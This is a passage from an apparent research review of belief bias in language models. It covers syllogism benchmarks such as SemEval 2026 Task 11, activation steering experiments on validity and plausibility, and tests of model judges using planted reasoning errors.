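Most items in the "agree" group are therefore invalid, and most in the "conflict" group are valid. A program that ignored the arguments and always answered "invalid" would get 64 of 82 right in the first group (78%) and 20 of 78 in the second (26%), so it would appear to have a belief bias of 52 percentage points.

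The same calculation applies to the models. Llama 3.3 70B accepted 46.7% of valid arguments and, judging by its precision, rejected about 91% of invalid ones. Had it done so regardless of content, the gap would have been 23 points. The actual gap was about 32 points, leaving roughly 9 attributable to belief. Gemma 3 accepted most arguments, valid or invalid, which alone would produce a gap of about 25 points in the opposite direction. The actual gap in that direction was only 14 points, so Gemma 3 also seems to favor believable conclusions, by about 11 points.

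These estimates are rough, because nonsense items may differ from the others in ways besides believability. They still suggest that belief bias in the weaker models was real but much smaller than the raw gaps, and that the best models had almost none.

### SemEval's competition on content effects

SemEval is a yearly series of shared tasks on the meaning of language. In Task 11 of its 2026 edition, systems had to judge whether syllogisms were valid, regardless of their plausibility. According to SemEval, the training data contained 960 syllogisms, all in English and labeled for validity and plausibility. Each of the four combinations of labels had between 234 and 246 syllogisms.

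In one training item, the premises are that not all canines are fish and that no fish are mammals, and the conclusion is that every canine is a mammal. The conclusion is true, but the argument is invalid because the premises would also be true if canines were reptiles. This combination of invalid reasoning and a plausible conclusion misled people most in 1983. The item's actual wording is more roundabout, with phrases such as "falls under the category of", so systems also have to interpret each sentence.

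The simplest subtask used English syllogisms like this one. Another added irrelevant premises and also required systems to identify the premises that the conclusion depends on. The other two subtasks repeated these two in 12 languages, including German, Chinese, Swahili and Telugu.

SemEval measures the content effect in two ways. The effect *within* plausibility levels is the difference in accuracy between valid and invalid arguments that are equally plausible. The effect *across* plausibility levels is the difference between plausible and implausible arguments that have the same validity. These invented accuracies show how to calculate both:

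| | Plausible | Implausible |
|---|---|---|
| **Valid** | 96% | 90% |
| **Invalid** | 72% | 86% |

- Within levels: the differences are 96 − 72 = 24 and 90 − 86 = 4, which average 14.
- Across levels: the differences are 96 − 90 = 6 and 86 − 72 = 14, which average 10.
- Total content effect: the average of 14 and 10, which is 12.

The calculation ignores the direction of each difference. Only the effect across levels measures how plausibility affects accuracy. The effect within levels also includes any general tendency to answer "valid" or "invalid". A system that got 95% of valid and 77% of invalid arguments right, regardless of their plausibility, would still have a total content effect of 9.

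*FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (Akinfaderin and Diallo, 2026) reports a similar result. In one test, a language model translated each syllogism into logic, and a solver, a program that checks formulas, decided whether it was valid. Translation mistakes usually broke the link between premises and conclusion, so the solver rejected nearly half of the valid arguments. Plausibility had little effect on accuracy, which was 50.5% for believable valid arguments and 53.9% for unbelievable ones, and 98.0% and 97.2% for the corresponding invalid arguments. Yet the total content effect was 26.28, which looks like a severe bias.

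### A ranking score that one error can almost halve

SemEval describes its ranking as a ratio of accuracy to total content effect, but a plain ratio would mean dividing by zero for a system with no effect. The formula that the teams report is

score = accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + total content effect))

where ln is the natural logarithm. For example, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *dutirshlee at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, report an accuracy of 96.34% and an effect of 2.15. The formula gives 96.34 / (1 + ln 3.15) = 44.86, exactly the score they report.

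The next table shows some results for the simplest subtask, which had 191 test items. Most of these results come from the leaderboard excerpts in Muhamad, Lopo and colleagues (2026), *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*.

| Result | Accuracy | Total content effect | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top entries | 100% | 0 | 100 |
| 12th place | 97.91% | 0.02 | 95.81 |
| 13th and 14th place | 99.48% | 1.06 | 57.68 |
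| Li and colleagues | 96.34% | 2.15 | 44.86 |

An accuracy of 99.48% means one error in 191. That error lowered accuracy in one of the four cells by about 2.1 points, which produced a total content effect of 1.06 and reduced the system's score by 42 points. The entry in 12th place made four errors. Its content effect was tiny, so it must have made one error in each cell, and the differences almost canceled out. It scored 38 points more than systems that made only one error.

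Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues (2026), in *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, show that this is a general weakness of the score. They consider an unbiased system that has the same chance *a* of being right on every item. Its errors will rarely fall evenly across the cells, and because the score ignores the direction of each difference, chance differences add up. With *N* items in each cell, the expected total content effect is approximately

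200 × √(a(1 − a) / (πN))

For a system that is right 98% of the time, with 48 items per cell, this comes to about 2.3. Such a system would typically score about 45, less than half of a perfect score, even though plausibility has no influence on its answers. Adding test items helps only slowly. With 1,000 items, a single error still lowers a perfect score by more than 15 points.

Kartáč and colleagues also simulated many unbiased systems and compared them with the real entries. Only four entries on the simplest subtask had a content effect significantly larger than chance would produce. The others may still have been biased, since 48 items per cell are too few to detect a small effect. But the ranking among the good systems mostly reflects where a few errors happened to fall.

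Their own team benefited from this on the hardest subtask, which combined irrelevant premises with 12 languages. It came fourth with 84.90% accuracy, ahead of Muhamad and colleagues, who had 91.15% accuracy and were also better at identifying the relevant premises. Accuracy in each of the four cells, with a margin of error, would have been more informative than the combined score.

### Perfect scores from a table of 24 forms

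At least nine entries had a perfect score on the simplest subtask. Several teams achieved this without asking a language model whether the conclusion follows.

Every statement in a standard syllogism has one of four types, each labeled with a letter: "all S are P" (A), "no S are P" (E), "some S are P" (I) and "some S are not P" (O). A syllogism has two premises and a conclusion, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 combinations of types. The term that appears in both premises but not in the conclusion can be the subject or the predicate of each premise, which gives four arrangements of each combination. Logicians traditionally count 24 of the resulting 256 forms as valid.

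Muhamad and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash rewrite each syllogism with letters in place of its terms. An ordinary program then identified the form and looked it up. In the invalid argument that all whales breathe air, all mammals breathe air, so all whales are mammals, the steps are:

1. The model rewrites it as "All A are B. All C are B. All A are C."
2. The program finds that all three statements are of type A.
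3. It finds that the shared term, B, is the predicate of both premises.
4. The table lists no valid form with these features, so the answer is "invalid".

Fu, He and colleagues (2026), in *YNJTC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, used much the same method and also scored 100. The method solves the task and is a sensible way to build a syllogism checker. But its success isn't evidence that language models reason by form, because the model only translates the argument and validity is looked up in the table. The method also can't handle arguments that aren't syllogisms.

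When Muhamad and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Flash for the verdict directly, it was 98.43% accurate without the table, so adding the table corrected only a few items, even though it raised the score from 45.74 to 100.

Shaikh, Naqi and colleagues (2026), in *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, provide better evidence of a network that ignores content. They trained small encoders from the DeBERTa family and used no table. For the simplest subtask, they trained on about 23,500 syllogisms, mostly generated by a program that combined the 256 forms with related nouns, unrelated nouns and meaningless symbols. The encoders had perfect scores on three of the four subtasks. In English without irrelevant premises, ordinary training on this data, with no special penalty for bias, was enough for a perfect score.

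A network that does this must have learned to ignore the nouns, but it may still have learned something close to the table, because its training data used the same forms as the test. Researchers could check by testing it on other kinds of valid arguments, such as ones that need all three of their premises. They also can't tell from answers alone how a model reaches a verdict, which is why Leonardo Bertolazzi and colleagues have studied how models represent validity and plausibility internally.

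Irrelevant premises and languages other than English caused more difficulty than the logic did. One item required the premises that no circles are three-sided and that all triangles are three-sided, but Muhamad and colleagues' system replaced the second with a premise about some isosceles triangles. On the hardest subtask, one of Shaikh and colleagues' encoders was right on 84.4% of items in the original languages and 89.1% after ChatGPT translated them into English.

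Some items also lost their structure in translation. In one, the English premise that every dog is a canine became "every *chien* is a *chien*" in French. This reduced the argument from three terms to two, and the version of Muhamad and colleagues' system that worked directly on the French text rejected it.

### Disputed labels

Logicians do not all agree that there are 24 valid forms. Consider this argument:

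- All unicorns have horns.
- All unicorns are horses.
- So some horses have horns.

This form is valid in Aristotle's logic because that logic assumes that the groups named have members. In modern logic, "all unicorns have horns" is true if there are no unicorns, so this form can have true premises and a false conclusion. Only 15 of the 24 forms are valid without the assumption that the groups have members.

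The competition follows Aristotle in assuming that the categories in a syllogism have members, as the organizers confirmed to Kartáč and colleagues. Akinfaderin and Diallo had reached the same conclusion from the data. They found seven syllogisms of the form "no M are P, all M are S, so some S are not P", which is valid only if at least one M exists, and all seven were labeled "valid".

Muhamad and colleagues discuss a test item with the premises "no bikes are cars" and "all bikes are vehicles" and the conclusion "some vehicles are bikes". Gemini 3 Flash accepted this argument, but the gold label is "invalid". They attribute the error to belief bias, since the conclusion is true in the real world. But if bikes exist, as the competition assumes, the second premise alone guarantees the conclusion, so the model's answer was logically correct.

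Kartáč and colleagues encountered a very similar item about birds and fish. They explain that it fails as a traditional syllogism because "birds" appears in all three statements, although the conclusion follows from the premises. A model asked whether the conclusion must be true would have no reason to reject the item for that reason.

Other labels were wrong. Their system disagreed with 21 of the first 500 training labels, and they judged that 10 of these contained logical errors. One item, labeled "invalid", was the valid argument that every animal is flightless and every bird is an animal, so there are no birds that are not flightless. The organizers seem to have corrected such mistakes in the test set, but some ambiguous sentences remained there. For example, "It is not true that any flower is a plant" can mean that no flowers are plants or only that some are not.

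When a system gets 98% or 99% of items right, a few such labels affect its score as much as its own errors do, so exact comparisons between scores this high are not very informative.

### Whether reasoning first removes the effect

Researchers have tested whether written reasoning protects models from belief bias, with mixed results. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that written reasoning often has the same bias as the direct answer. In one example, a model called an invalid syllogism a classic case of a valid argument and then gave reasons for accepting it.

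Akinfaderin and Diallo tested prompts whose worked examples either included written reasoning or left it out. Adding the reasoning raised the content effect from 3.83 to 10.11 for Llama 4 Maverick but lowered it from 11.37 to 5.20 for Qwen3-32B. Chance may explain much of both changes, because each test used only 200 syllogisms. By Kartáč and colleagues' formula, an unbiased system with 88% accuracy would show an effect of about 5 on a sample of that size.

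The evidence that reasoning helps is clearer for problems about order. *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks* (2026) describes tests in which models had to infer how two items compare from a ranking in the prompt. Some rankings matched the real-world order and others reversed it. When Qwen3-32B answered directly about a reversed ranking of US states by population, it mostly followed the real populations and did worse than guessing, except on neighboring states. Across models and topics, accuracy on reversed rankings rose when models reasoned first. This suggests that models rely on what they already know when they answer directly, and need further steps to use the premises instead.

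GPT-5, released in August 2025 and since superseded, still made some errors. In *An AI Monkey Gets Grapes for Sure* (2026), it had to decide for each of the 256 forms whether the statements could all be true together, and draw a diagram if they could. It was right on 239 forms (93.4%) when the terms were ordinary words, and on all 256 only when they were long random strings. This pattern is consistent with interference from content. However, about a tenth of the correct answers with random strings came with a wrong diagram, so a perfect score did not mean the explanations were right.

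The set-up of a test can matter more than the choice of model. The small open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B was 99.5% accurate on Poddar and colleagues' syllogisms but never did better than 79% in Akinfaderin and Diallo's tests. SemEval's sentences are more convoluted, and some of its training labels are wrong. Akinfaderin and Diallo also counted an answer as "invalid" whenever their program could not read it, which may have lowered the score further. A report that a model reasons well or badly about syllogisms therefore means little without details of the test.

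*Thinking in Schemas* (Ranaldi, Ranaldi and colleagues, 2026) presents Boethius, a method intended to make a model's reasoning follow the argument's form. The model first works out the logical form from the structure of the premises, then applies it to the actual argument and judges whether the argument is valid. Ranaldi and colleagues report that this improved accuracy and substantially reduced content effects, both in large models that received only instructions and in smaller ones trained on examples of the procedure.

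Boethius provides better evidence about language models than the lookup systems do, because the model carries out the reasoning itself. But the method instructs the model to separate form from content, so success shows only that a model can do this when guided, not whether it would when a user simply asks if an argument is good.

### From syllogisms to everyday arguments

Syllogisms are useful in experiments because they are easier to judge than everyday arguments. They state every premise, and the conclusion either follows or doesn't. If a model accepts an invalid syllogism because its conclusion is true, it will probably make the same mistake with longer arguments, where the fault is harder to see. Success on syllogisms is weaker evidence of how a model will handle everyday arguments, because most of those are not meant to be deductively valid.

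Models that do well on syllogisms can be worse at judging everyday arguments. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026) compares formal validity with what people would accept in everyday reasoning. When the two conflicted, reasoning models tended to follow formal validity, while other models tended to follow the everyday standard. GPT-OSS-120B accepted only 12.1% of the arguments that are formally invalid but acceptable in ordinary life, and it rejected all of those that fail by both standards.

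That strictness is correct when the question is whether a conclusion must be true, but under it the inference about black ravens would fail along with the one about bad Hondas. Judging those arguments requires knowledge about samples, ravens and cars, and the syllogism experiments reward a model for ignoring that kind of content.

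## How models represent validity and plausibility internally

Syllogism tests show which arguments a model gets wrong, but different processes could produce the same errors. The model might never work out whether the conclusion follows, or it might work this out but its knowledge of the world then overrides the result. Researchers look for evidence of such processes in the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. At each layer, or stage of processing, the model represents every token as a list of thousands of numbers. Researchers can check whether these lists differ between valid and invalid arguments, and can change the numbers to see whether the answer changes.

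### Content effects in ten open models

Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, studied both properties in ten models from the Qwen-2.5, Qwen-3 and Gemma-3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. They built 1,280 syllogisms from the 64 possible pairs of premises. Each pair appears with ten sets of related terms, such as labradors, dogs and canines, once with a true conclusion and once with a false one. About 42% of the syllogisms are valid. In a separate task, the models judged whether single statements, such as "All evergreens are pines", were true.

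The table shows the accuracy of two of the models when they had to answer "valid" or "invalid" directly.

| Argument | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, plausible conclusion | 100.00% | 97.33% |
| Valid, implausible conclusion | 60.92% | 60.92% |
| Invalid, plausible conclusion | 67.50% | 90.83% |
| Invalid, implausible conclusion | 98.04% | 97.06% |

The content effect is the average of two differences, one for valid and one for invalid arguments. For Qwen2.5-32B:

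- Valid arguments: 100.00 − 60.92 = 39.08
- Invalid arguments: 98.04 − 67.50 = 30.54
- Content effect: (39.08 + 30.54) / 2 = 34.81 points, or 0.348

A score of 1 means that the model's answers depend only on plausibility. Unlike SemEval's measure, this one keeps the sign of each difference, so a model that always answered "valid" would score 0.

Qwen3-14B had a content effect of 0.213, mostly because it rejected valid arguments with false conclusions. It correctly rejected over 90% of the invalid arguments with true conclusions, the cases where a non sequitur is easiest to miss.

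Written reasoning reduced the effect to 0.096 for Qwen2.5-32B and 0.014 for Qwen3-14B. It made no difference for Qwen3-32B, whose effect was already only 0.063.

### A direction for validity

To find out how a model represents validity, Bertolazzi and colleagues computed a "direction" for it at each layer:

1. Give the model many syllogisms and record its activations at the last token before its answer.
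2. Sort the syllogisms by the model's own answer, whether or not that answer is correct.
3. Average the activations in the "valid" group, and do the same for the "invalid" group.
4. Subtract the "invalid" average from the "valid" average.

Suppose activations had only two numbers, and the averages were (3, 1) for "valid" and (1, 2) for "invalid". The validity direction would be their difference, (2, −1). Adding it to the activations of an argument at (1.2, 1.9), close to the "invalid" average, moves them to (3.2, 0.9), close to the "valid" average. Steering means making this kind of change and letting the model continue its computation from the new numbers.

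Bertolazzi and colleagues always steered against the model's original answer and counted how often the answer flipped. Steering in early layers almost never flipped it, but steering in some late layers flipped it nearly every time. A plausibility direction, computed in the same way from "true" and "false" answers to single statements, was just as effective on the plausibility task.

### The overlap between validity and plausibility

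The validity and plausibility directions were similar. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. If the plausibility direction in the two-number example were (2, 1), its cosine similarity with the validity direction would be (2 × 2 − 1 × 1) / 5 = 0.6. For the two main models, Bertolazzi and colleagues report average similarities of 0.53 to 0.64 over the layers where steering worked well, although their text also gives 0.48 as the lower end.

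They compared this with directions from two control tasks, in which the model decided which of two terms, such as "pines" and "trees", was the broader category, and classified requests as harmful or harmless. The cosines between these directions and the validity direction were between −0.17 and 0.13.

Steering with the plausibility direction in some late layers also flipped most validity judgments, and steering with the validity direction did the same to judgments of truth. This held in all ten models except Qwen3-4B, where only about half of the answers flipped.

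Models whose validity and plausibility directions were more similar tended to have larger content effects. Across 57 combinations of model, prompting style and wording, an increase of 0.1 in cosine similarity was associated with an increase of about 0.056 in the content effect (p = 0.017). The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.010 to 0.101, and the data come from only ten models.

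Answering directly instead of reasoning first was associated with a much larger rise of 0.188, but the cosine did not differ significantly between the two conditions. The overlap therefore doesn't explain why written reasoning helps, and a model can have overlapping directions but hardly any bias.

Bertolazzi and colleagues also tried to remove the bias. They took the average activations during the validity task, subtracted the average during the plausibility task, and added 1.5 times the difference at one layer. The content effect fell from 0.348 to 0.072 in Qwen2.5-32B and from 0.213 to 0.043 in Qwen3-14B. They chose the layer based on its results, so these figures probably overstate the improvement somewhat.

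In Qwen2.5-32B, accuracy barely changed, from 81.62% to 82.21%. Because accuracy here is the unweighted average of the four cells, we can calculate that it rose from about 64% to 79% where logic and plausibility conflict, and fell from 99% to about 86% where they agree. The intervention spread the errors more evenly without making the model much better at logic. In Qwen3-14B, accuracy reportedly rose from 86.54% to 96.70%. That would be a real improvement, but the main results give the same figure for this model with written reasoning, so it may be a copying error.

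### Steering towards correct answers

Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, computed a steering direction by subtracting a model's average activations when it judged validity incorrectly from its average activations when it judged validity correctly. They tested eight models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Adding a fixed multiple of this direction to the activations raised the accuracy of Llama 3.2 1B from 58.17% to 73.56%. In Gemma 2 9B, it reduced the content effect but slightly lowered accuracy.

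For two models, no fixed multiple of the direction helped. Valentino and colleagues found that adding the direction generally improved accuracy on invalid arguments, while subtracting it improved accuracy on valid ones. A direction for better reasoning should have improved accuracy on both, so this one seems mostly to have changed how likely the models were to give one answer or the other.

Their improved method, K-CAST, uses this pattern. For each new argument, a classifier finds the training arguments with the most similar activations and takes a vote of their gold labels. The method then steers the model towards the winning label. This raised the accuracy of Llama 3.2 3B from 77.79% to 92.60%, which is evidence that the activations contain information about validity that the model doesn't use in its answers. But the training and test arguments drew on the same list of syllogistic forms,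 so the classifier may have just recognized the forms.

Steering with the fixed directions had mixed effects on other reasoning tasks. On ProntoQA, which requires deductions from several premises, accuracy rose from 49.6% to 53.6% for Llama 3.2 1B but fell from 62.2% to 52.2% for Gemma 2 9B. None of the three models tested improved on Rulebreakers, where formally valid inferences differ from factually acceptable ones. This suggests that such steering may not work well on everyday arguments.

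*Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* describes a more flexible method. Small networks predict what a model's activations would have been if the syllogism had used letters instead of words, and blend the prediction into the real activations. The score was accuracy multiplied by 1 minus the accuracy gap between items where logic and belief agree and items where they conflict. Its average over six models rose from 58.1 to 97.0 in English and, with the same networks trained only on English, from 52.0 to 68.4 in Bengali, Swahili and Telugu. Training also used validity labels, pulling each prediction towards an example with the same validity and away from one with the opposite validity. The networks may therefore have learned partly to classify arguments, as K-CAST does.

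### A circuit for completing syllogisms

Steering doesn't reveal how a model connects the premises. Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, looked for the parts of GPT-2 Medium, a small model from 2019, that make this connection. They gave it texts like "All men are humans. All humans are mortal. Therefore, all men are" and compared the scores it gave "mortal" and "humans" as the next word.

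They worked mainly with attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text. To find the important ones, they broke the link between the premises by changing the second "humans" to an unrelated term. They then restored the original activations one part at a time to see which parts brought back the right answer. With letters in place of words ("All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are"), the process was roughly as follows:

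1. Some early heads favor B, because the text has already said "all A are B".
2. Other heads detect that B occurs in both premises.
3. One head uses this to suppress B.
4. Later heads copy C to the end of the text, and the model predicts C.

Removing these heads made the model worse at syllogisms of this form, whether the terms were letters or words and whether the premises were true or false. Keeping only these heads restored its performance when the terms were letters or the premises were true, but not when a premise was false, as in "All people are blond". Replacing the subject, such as "pilots", with another doesn't affect whether "blond" follows from the premises. Such changes had almost no effect on the model's preference for the right answer when the terms were letters, but often weakened it when they were words. Kim and colleagues infer that other heads, which carry knowledge about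 the world, interfere with the reasoning.

This process falls far short of checking validity. In "All whales breathe air, all mammals breathe air, so all whales are", suppressing the repeated term and copying the remaining one would produce the invalid conclusion "mammals". Kim and colleagues studied only valid forms, so their results don't rule out this error. They found similar patterns in several other small models, including Llama 3.2 1B.

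### What steering shows about cause

If adding a direction to a model's activations changes its answers, activations along that direction can influence those answers. This doesn't show that the model normally uses the direction to judge arguments, or that steering changed any reasoning.

In *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, Yuan and Vlachos (2026) found that Llama 3.2 1B labeled every item in their test as an entailment, even "Alice is married to Bob, so Alice is married to Alice". Steering at a late layer seemed to fix this completely when they applied it only to items whose correct label was "contradiction". When they applied it to 500 entailments of kinds that the model had handled well, accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4%, because the steered model labeled most of them contradictions.

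Directly raising the score of the word "contradiction" had the same effect as steering. Steering only at the final answer had the full effect, while steering only during the written reasoning had none. The direction had changed which label the model gave without changing its reasoning.

Bertolazzi and colleagues' directions could have the same weakness. They come from the last token before the answer, with examples grouped by that answer, and work only in late layers. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports that in Gemma and OLMo models, directions of this kind worked only in late layers, where they lined up with the output words. A direction that merely made the word "valid" more likely would also flip nearly every answer, so the high flip rates are weak evidence about how the models judge inferences.

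### A shared direction for "correct"

Cross-steering is harder to explain this way because the two tasks use different answer words. Making "true" more likely would not by itself turn "invalid" into "valid". But "true" and "valid" both mean that something is correct, so the model might represent any favorable verdict with one direction.

The control tasks rule out two simpler explanations for the overlap. Both controls also had two possible answers, so a binary choice alone doesn't explain it. The category task used the same terms as the syllogisms, so shared vocabulary alone doesn't explain it either. But neither control involved judging whether something was correct, so the overlap could still arise because validity and plausibility both require that judgment.

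Models may represent their verdicts in a similar way across different tasks. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained simple classifiers on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B. A classifier trained on two-step sums such as "(37 + 15) − 4 = 48" was poor at separating true from false statements about cities. When the prompts asked the model to assess each statement, the classifier separated them almost perfectly. Asking for a verdict therefore seems to bring out something common to arithmetic and geography.

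Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, found both shared and separate truth directions in Llama 3.3 70B. Classifiers trained on one kind of truth, such as empirical facts, worked well on others, including logic and fiction. After removing the shared directions, they still found directions that worked for only one kind of truth. Ordinary cosine similarity predicted only moderately well whether a classifier would transfer (R² = 0.56). Giving more weight to directions in which the activations vary a lot raised R² to 0.98. A cosine of about 0.6 is therefore hard to interpret without that correction.

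A shared verdict direction could still cause belief bias. A true conclusion might push the activations towards "correct", which the model might then treat as "valid". Alternatively, the model might compute the two verdicts separately and use the same direction only to express them, in which case the overlap would not bias either verdict. The correlation with content effects slightly favors the first explanation.

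A better control task would be judging whether simple sums are correct. If the validity direction resembles the direction for correct sums as closely as it resembles the plausibility direction, the overlap isn't specific to plausibility. Researchers could also ask the model "Is this argument invalid?", so that the right answer for a valid argument is "no", and check whether the overlap remains.

### Small open models and frontier models

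These experiments require access to a model's activations, which outside researchers generally have only for open-weight models. All the models in these experiments are from 2025 or earlier, and the largest that Bertolazzi and colleagues tested has 32 billion parameters.

The best models of that time already showed little of this bias. Poddar and colleagues measured a belief gap of just 0.9 points in Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example. A frontier model might have the same overlapping directions and still judge syllogisms correctly, as several of the Qwen models did once they reasoned in writing. Kim and colleagues found that the roles of attention heads became more complex in larger versions of GPT-2, so a circuit found in a small model may not carry over to a larger one.

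The results apply most directly to small models that give a verdict without reasoning first, as an inexpensive argument checker might. Bertolazzi and colleagues don't explain how the overlap arises, even in these models. They suspect it comes from the training text, where most valid arguments probably also have true premises. A model trained on few examples of valid reasoning from false premises gets little training in telling "valid" from "true".

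## Tests of model judges with planted reasoning errors

Researchers can test any model judge, even one whose activations they can't see, by changing the text it reads. They take reasoning that people have already checked, alter one step so that it no longer follows, and ask the judge about it. Since they know where they put the error, they don't need annotators to find it. Most of these tests use mathematics, where a step is supposed to follow with certainty and people disagree less about what counts as an error.

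### Replacing one step in a correct solution

For *C²-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) started from PRM800K, a collection of model-written solutions to competition mathematics problems, with human labels on every step. They kept 450 solutions, with a median length of 13 steps, in which annotators had judged every step correct and useful. They then instructed a language model to rewrite one step from the middle of each solution so that it was still plausible on its own but no longer followed from the earlier steps, for example by reversing an inequality, swapping two quantities or applying the wrong rule.

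A very short solution shows how this works:

1. 3x + 5 = 20
2. 3x = 15
3. x = 5

A planted error might change step 2 to "3x = 25". In the easier task, the judge receives step 1 and the altered step 2, and classifies whether step 2 follows from step 1. In the harder task, it receives the whole solution and outputs the number of the first step that does not follow, or reports that there is none. Mittal and Arike also ran both tasks on the original solutions to count false alarms.

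| Judge | Altered steps rejected | Original steps rejected | Altered step located exactly | Original solutions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 11.4% | 57.6% | 54.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7% | 29.6% | 55.8% | 49.3% |
| o4-mini | 92.0% | 10.4% | 68.0% | 40.4% |

All three judges date from 2025, and much stronger models now exist. o4-mini still did well on single steps. It rejected 92% of the flawed steps that a model had written to look plausible, and only about 10% of the original steps. A judge that went by plausibility alone could not have done this. DeepSeek-V3.1 caught slightly more of the flawed steps but rejected nearly three times as many originals.

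o4-mini's false alarm rate of 10.4% is still high for checking a whole solution step by step. If each model's false alarm rate is the same for every step, o4-mini would wrongly reject about 1.2 of the 12 good steps in a typical altered solution, and DeepSeek-V3.1 about 3.6.

The judges were much worse at locating the error than at reporting that one existed. They reported an error in 88% to 94% of the altered solutions but named the right step in only 56% to 68%. They also reported errors in about half of the original solutions, so some of their reports on the altered ones were probably unrelated to the planted error. They tended to name a step that was too early, and o4-mini's answers were early by an average of 1.2 steps. Mittal and Arike suggest that judges stop at the first step that looks suspicious.

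A simpler explanation for many of the false alarms is that the judge may not have seen the problem. The published prompts appear to include only the solution's steps. A step that uses a number from the problem would then seem unsupported, most often near the beginning of a solution. PRM800K's annotators also judged whether each step was correct, not whether the solution stated everything the step depended on, so a judge that objects to a leap in one of these "perfect" solutions may be right.

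### How o4-mini explained its verdicts

Mittal and Arike read the short explanations o4-mini gave with its verdicts on single steps. When it caught an altered step, it used phrases such as "does not follow" and "contradicts prior context". When it wrongly accepted one, it wrote that the step "directly follows" or was "a valid next step". The researchers take this as a sign that the judge relies on plausibility instead of verifying the step.

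This is weak evidence because the prompt asked whether the step follows, and a judge that thinks it does will naturally say so. A better comparison would be with o4-mini's explanations for good steps that it rightly accepted. If "directly follows" is just as common there, the phrase only indicates the model's verdict and doesn't show how the model reached it.

The altered steps that o4-mini caught had a higher density of mathematical symbols than those it missed (0.235 against 0.139). It caught 93% to 95% of errors that changed only a number or an operator, but 81% of those that reworded much of the step. There were only 37 such rewordings, so chance may account for part of the gap. Still, the pattern is consistent with a judge that can check a calculation but is more likely to accept a sentence without checking it. If so, it would do worse on everyday arguments, which rarely contain anything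 to calculate.

### Whether planted errors are real and typical

A replaced step may still be true. Mittal and Arike's example of a changed number is "5! = 120" becoming "4! = 24", and both equations are correct. The new step may be useless for solving the problem, but a judge that accepts it has made no arithmetic error. Mittal and Arike don't describe any human check of the replacements. They point out that all three judges rejected 79.8% of them, which suggests that most were faulty but doesn't show whether the rest were. o4-mini accepted 36 of the 450 altered steps. If 18 of those 36 were valid, half of its apparent misses would be correct answers.

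Planted errors can also be easier to detect than natural ones. In the short solution above, "x = 5" still follows "3x = 25" because the researchers change only one step. Someone who made that mistake while solving the problem would have gone on to "x = 25/3". A judge that reads the whole solution can notice that step 2 is inconsistent with the steps before and after it, a clue that natural errors often don't provide. The model that writes the errors may also produce recurring patterns that make them easier to recognize.

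These tests therefore measure how well judges catch one kind of error. They can't show how often a judge would catch the mistakes models make on their own, or how often it would raise false alarms on text that contains several errors.

### Missing steps

Mittal and Arike also deleted between 10% and 70% of the middle steps from each solution and asked the judges to rate its completeness from 0 to 4. With 70% deleted, the average ratings were still between 2.9 and 3.3, where 3 means that most of the relevant steps are present. GPT-4.1 gave an average rating of 2.2 when given the original solution and a list of the missing steps.

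The judges may have supplied the missing reasoning themselves, as judges did in another benchmark, LogicGraph. But the reference ratings also came from a model, and its prompt specified exactly what was missing. A lenient rating is also a different fault from accepting a non sequitur. Without step 2, "x = 5" still follows from "3x + 5 = 20", and most readers wouldn't need the step.

### Fluent reasoning for wrong answers

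A model's reasoning can also mislead a judge about whether its answer is correct. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, had a model write out its reasoning before answering questions. Judges then decided whether each answer was correct, seeing either the answer alone or the answer with its reasoning. The table shows how many of Qwen3-8B's answers to 500 factual questions each judge accepted. Only 23.2% of those answers were correct.

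| Judge | Accepted, answer only | Accepted, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.8% | 93.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.8% | 88.0% |
| GPT-4o | 44.0% | 41.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 55.8% | 35.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43.0% | 18.8% |

Reading the reasoning made the weak judges far more likely to accept wrong answers. On 34% of the questions, Qwen3-8B first rejected a wrong answer, then accepted it after reading the reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did this on only 0.6% of the questions, while on 16.6% the reasoning helped it reject a wrong answer it had first accepted.

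One example question was about a woman in the music video for Green Day's song "21 Guns". The reasoning placed the song on the wrong album, continued consistently from there, and ended with the wrong name. The album error can alert a judge with the relevant factual knowledge, but without that knowledge the reasoning appears coherent. Factual knowledge may therefore explain much of the gap between weak and strong judges, apart from any difference in how they assess inferences.

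All the judges, including the strong ones, accepted more answers after reading reasoning by DeepSeek-V3.1, a stronger writer than Qwen3-8B. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also sometimes rejected too many answers. On a set of easy arithmetic problems where 94% of the answers were right, it accepted only 68.4% after reading the reasoning.

To find out what the judges were responding to, Tu and colleagues inserted four irrelevant sentences into the reasoning, such as a statement that the Earth orbits the Sun once every 365 days. In another condition, all four sentences were false. For example, "365 days" became "100 days". The next table shows the percentage of answers that judges accepted. Tu and colleagues report that 44.8% of the answers in this test were correct.

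| Judge | Unchanged reasoning | True sentences at start | False sentences at start | True sentences at end | False sentences at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.2 | 92.8 | 95.2 | 95.4 | 95.6 |
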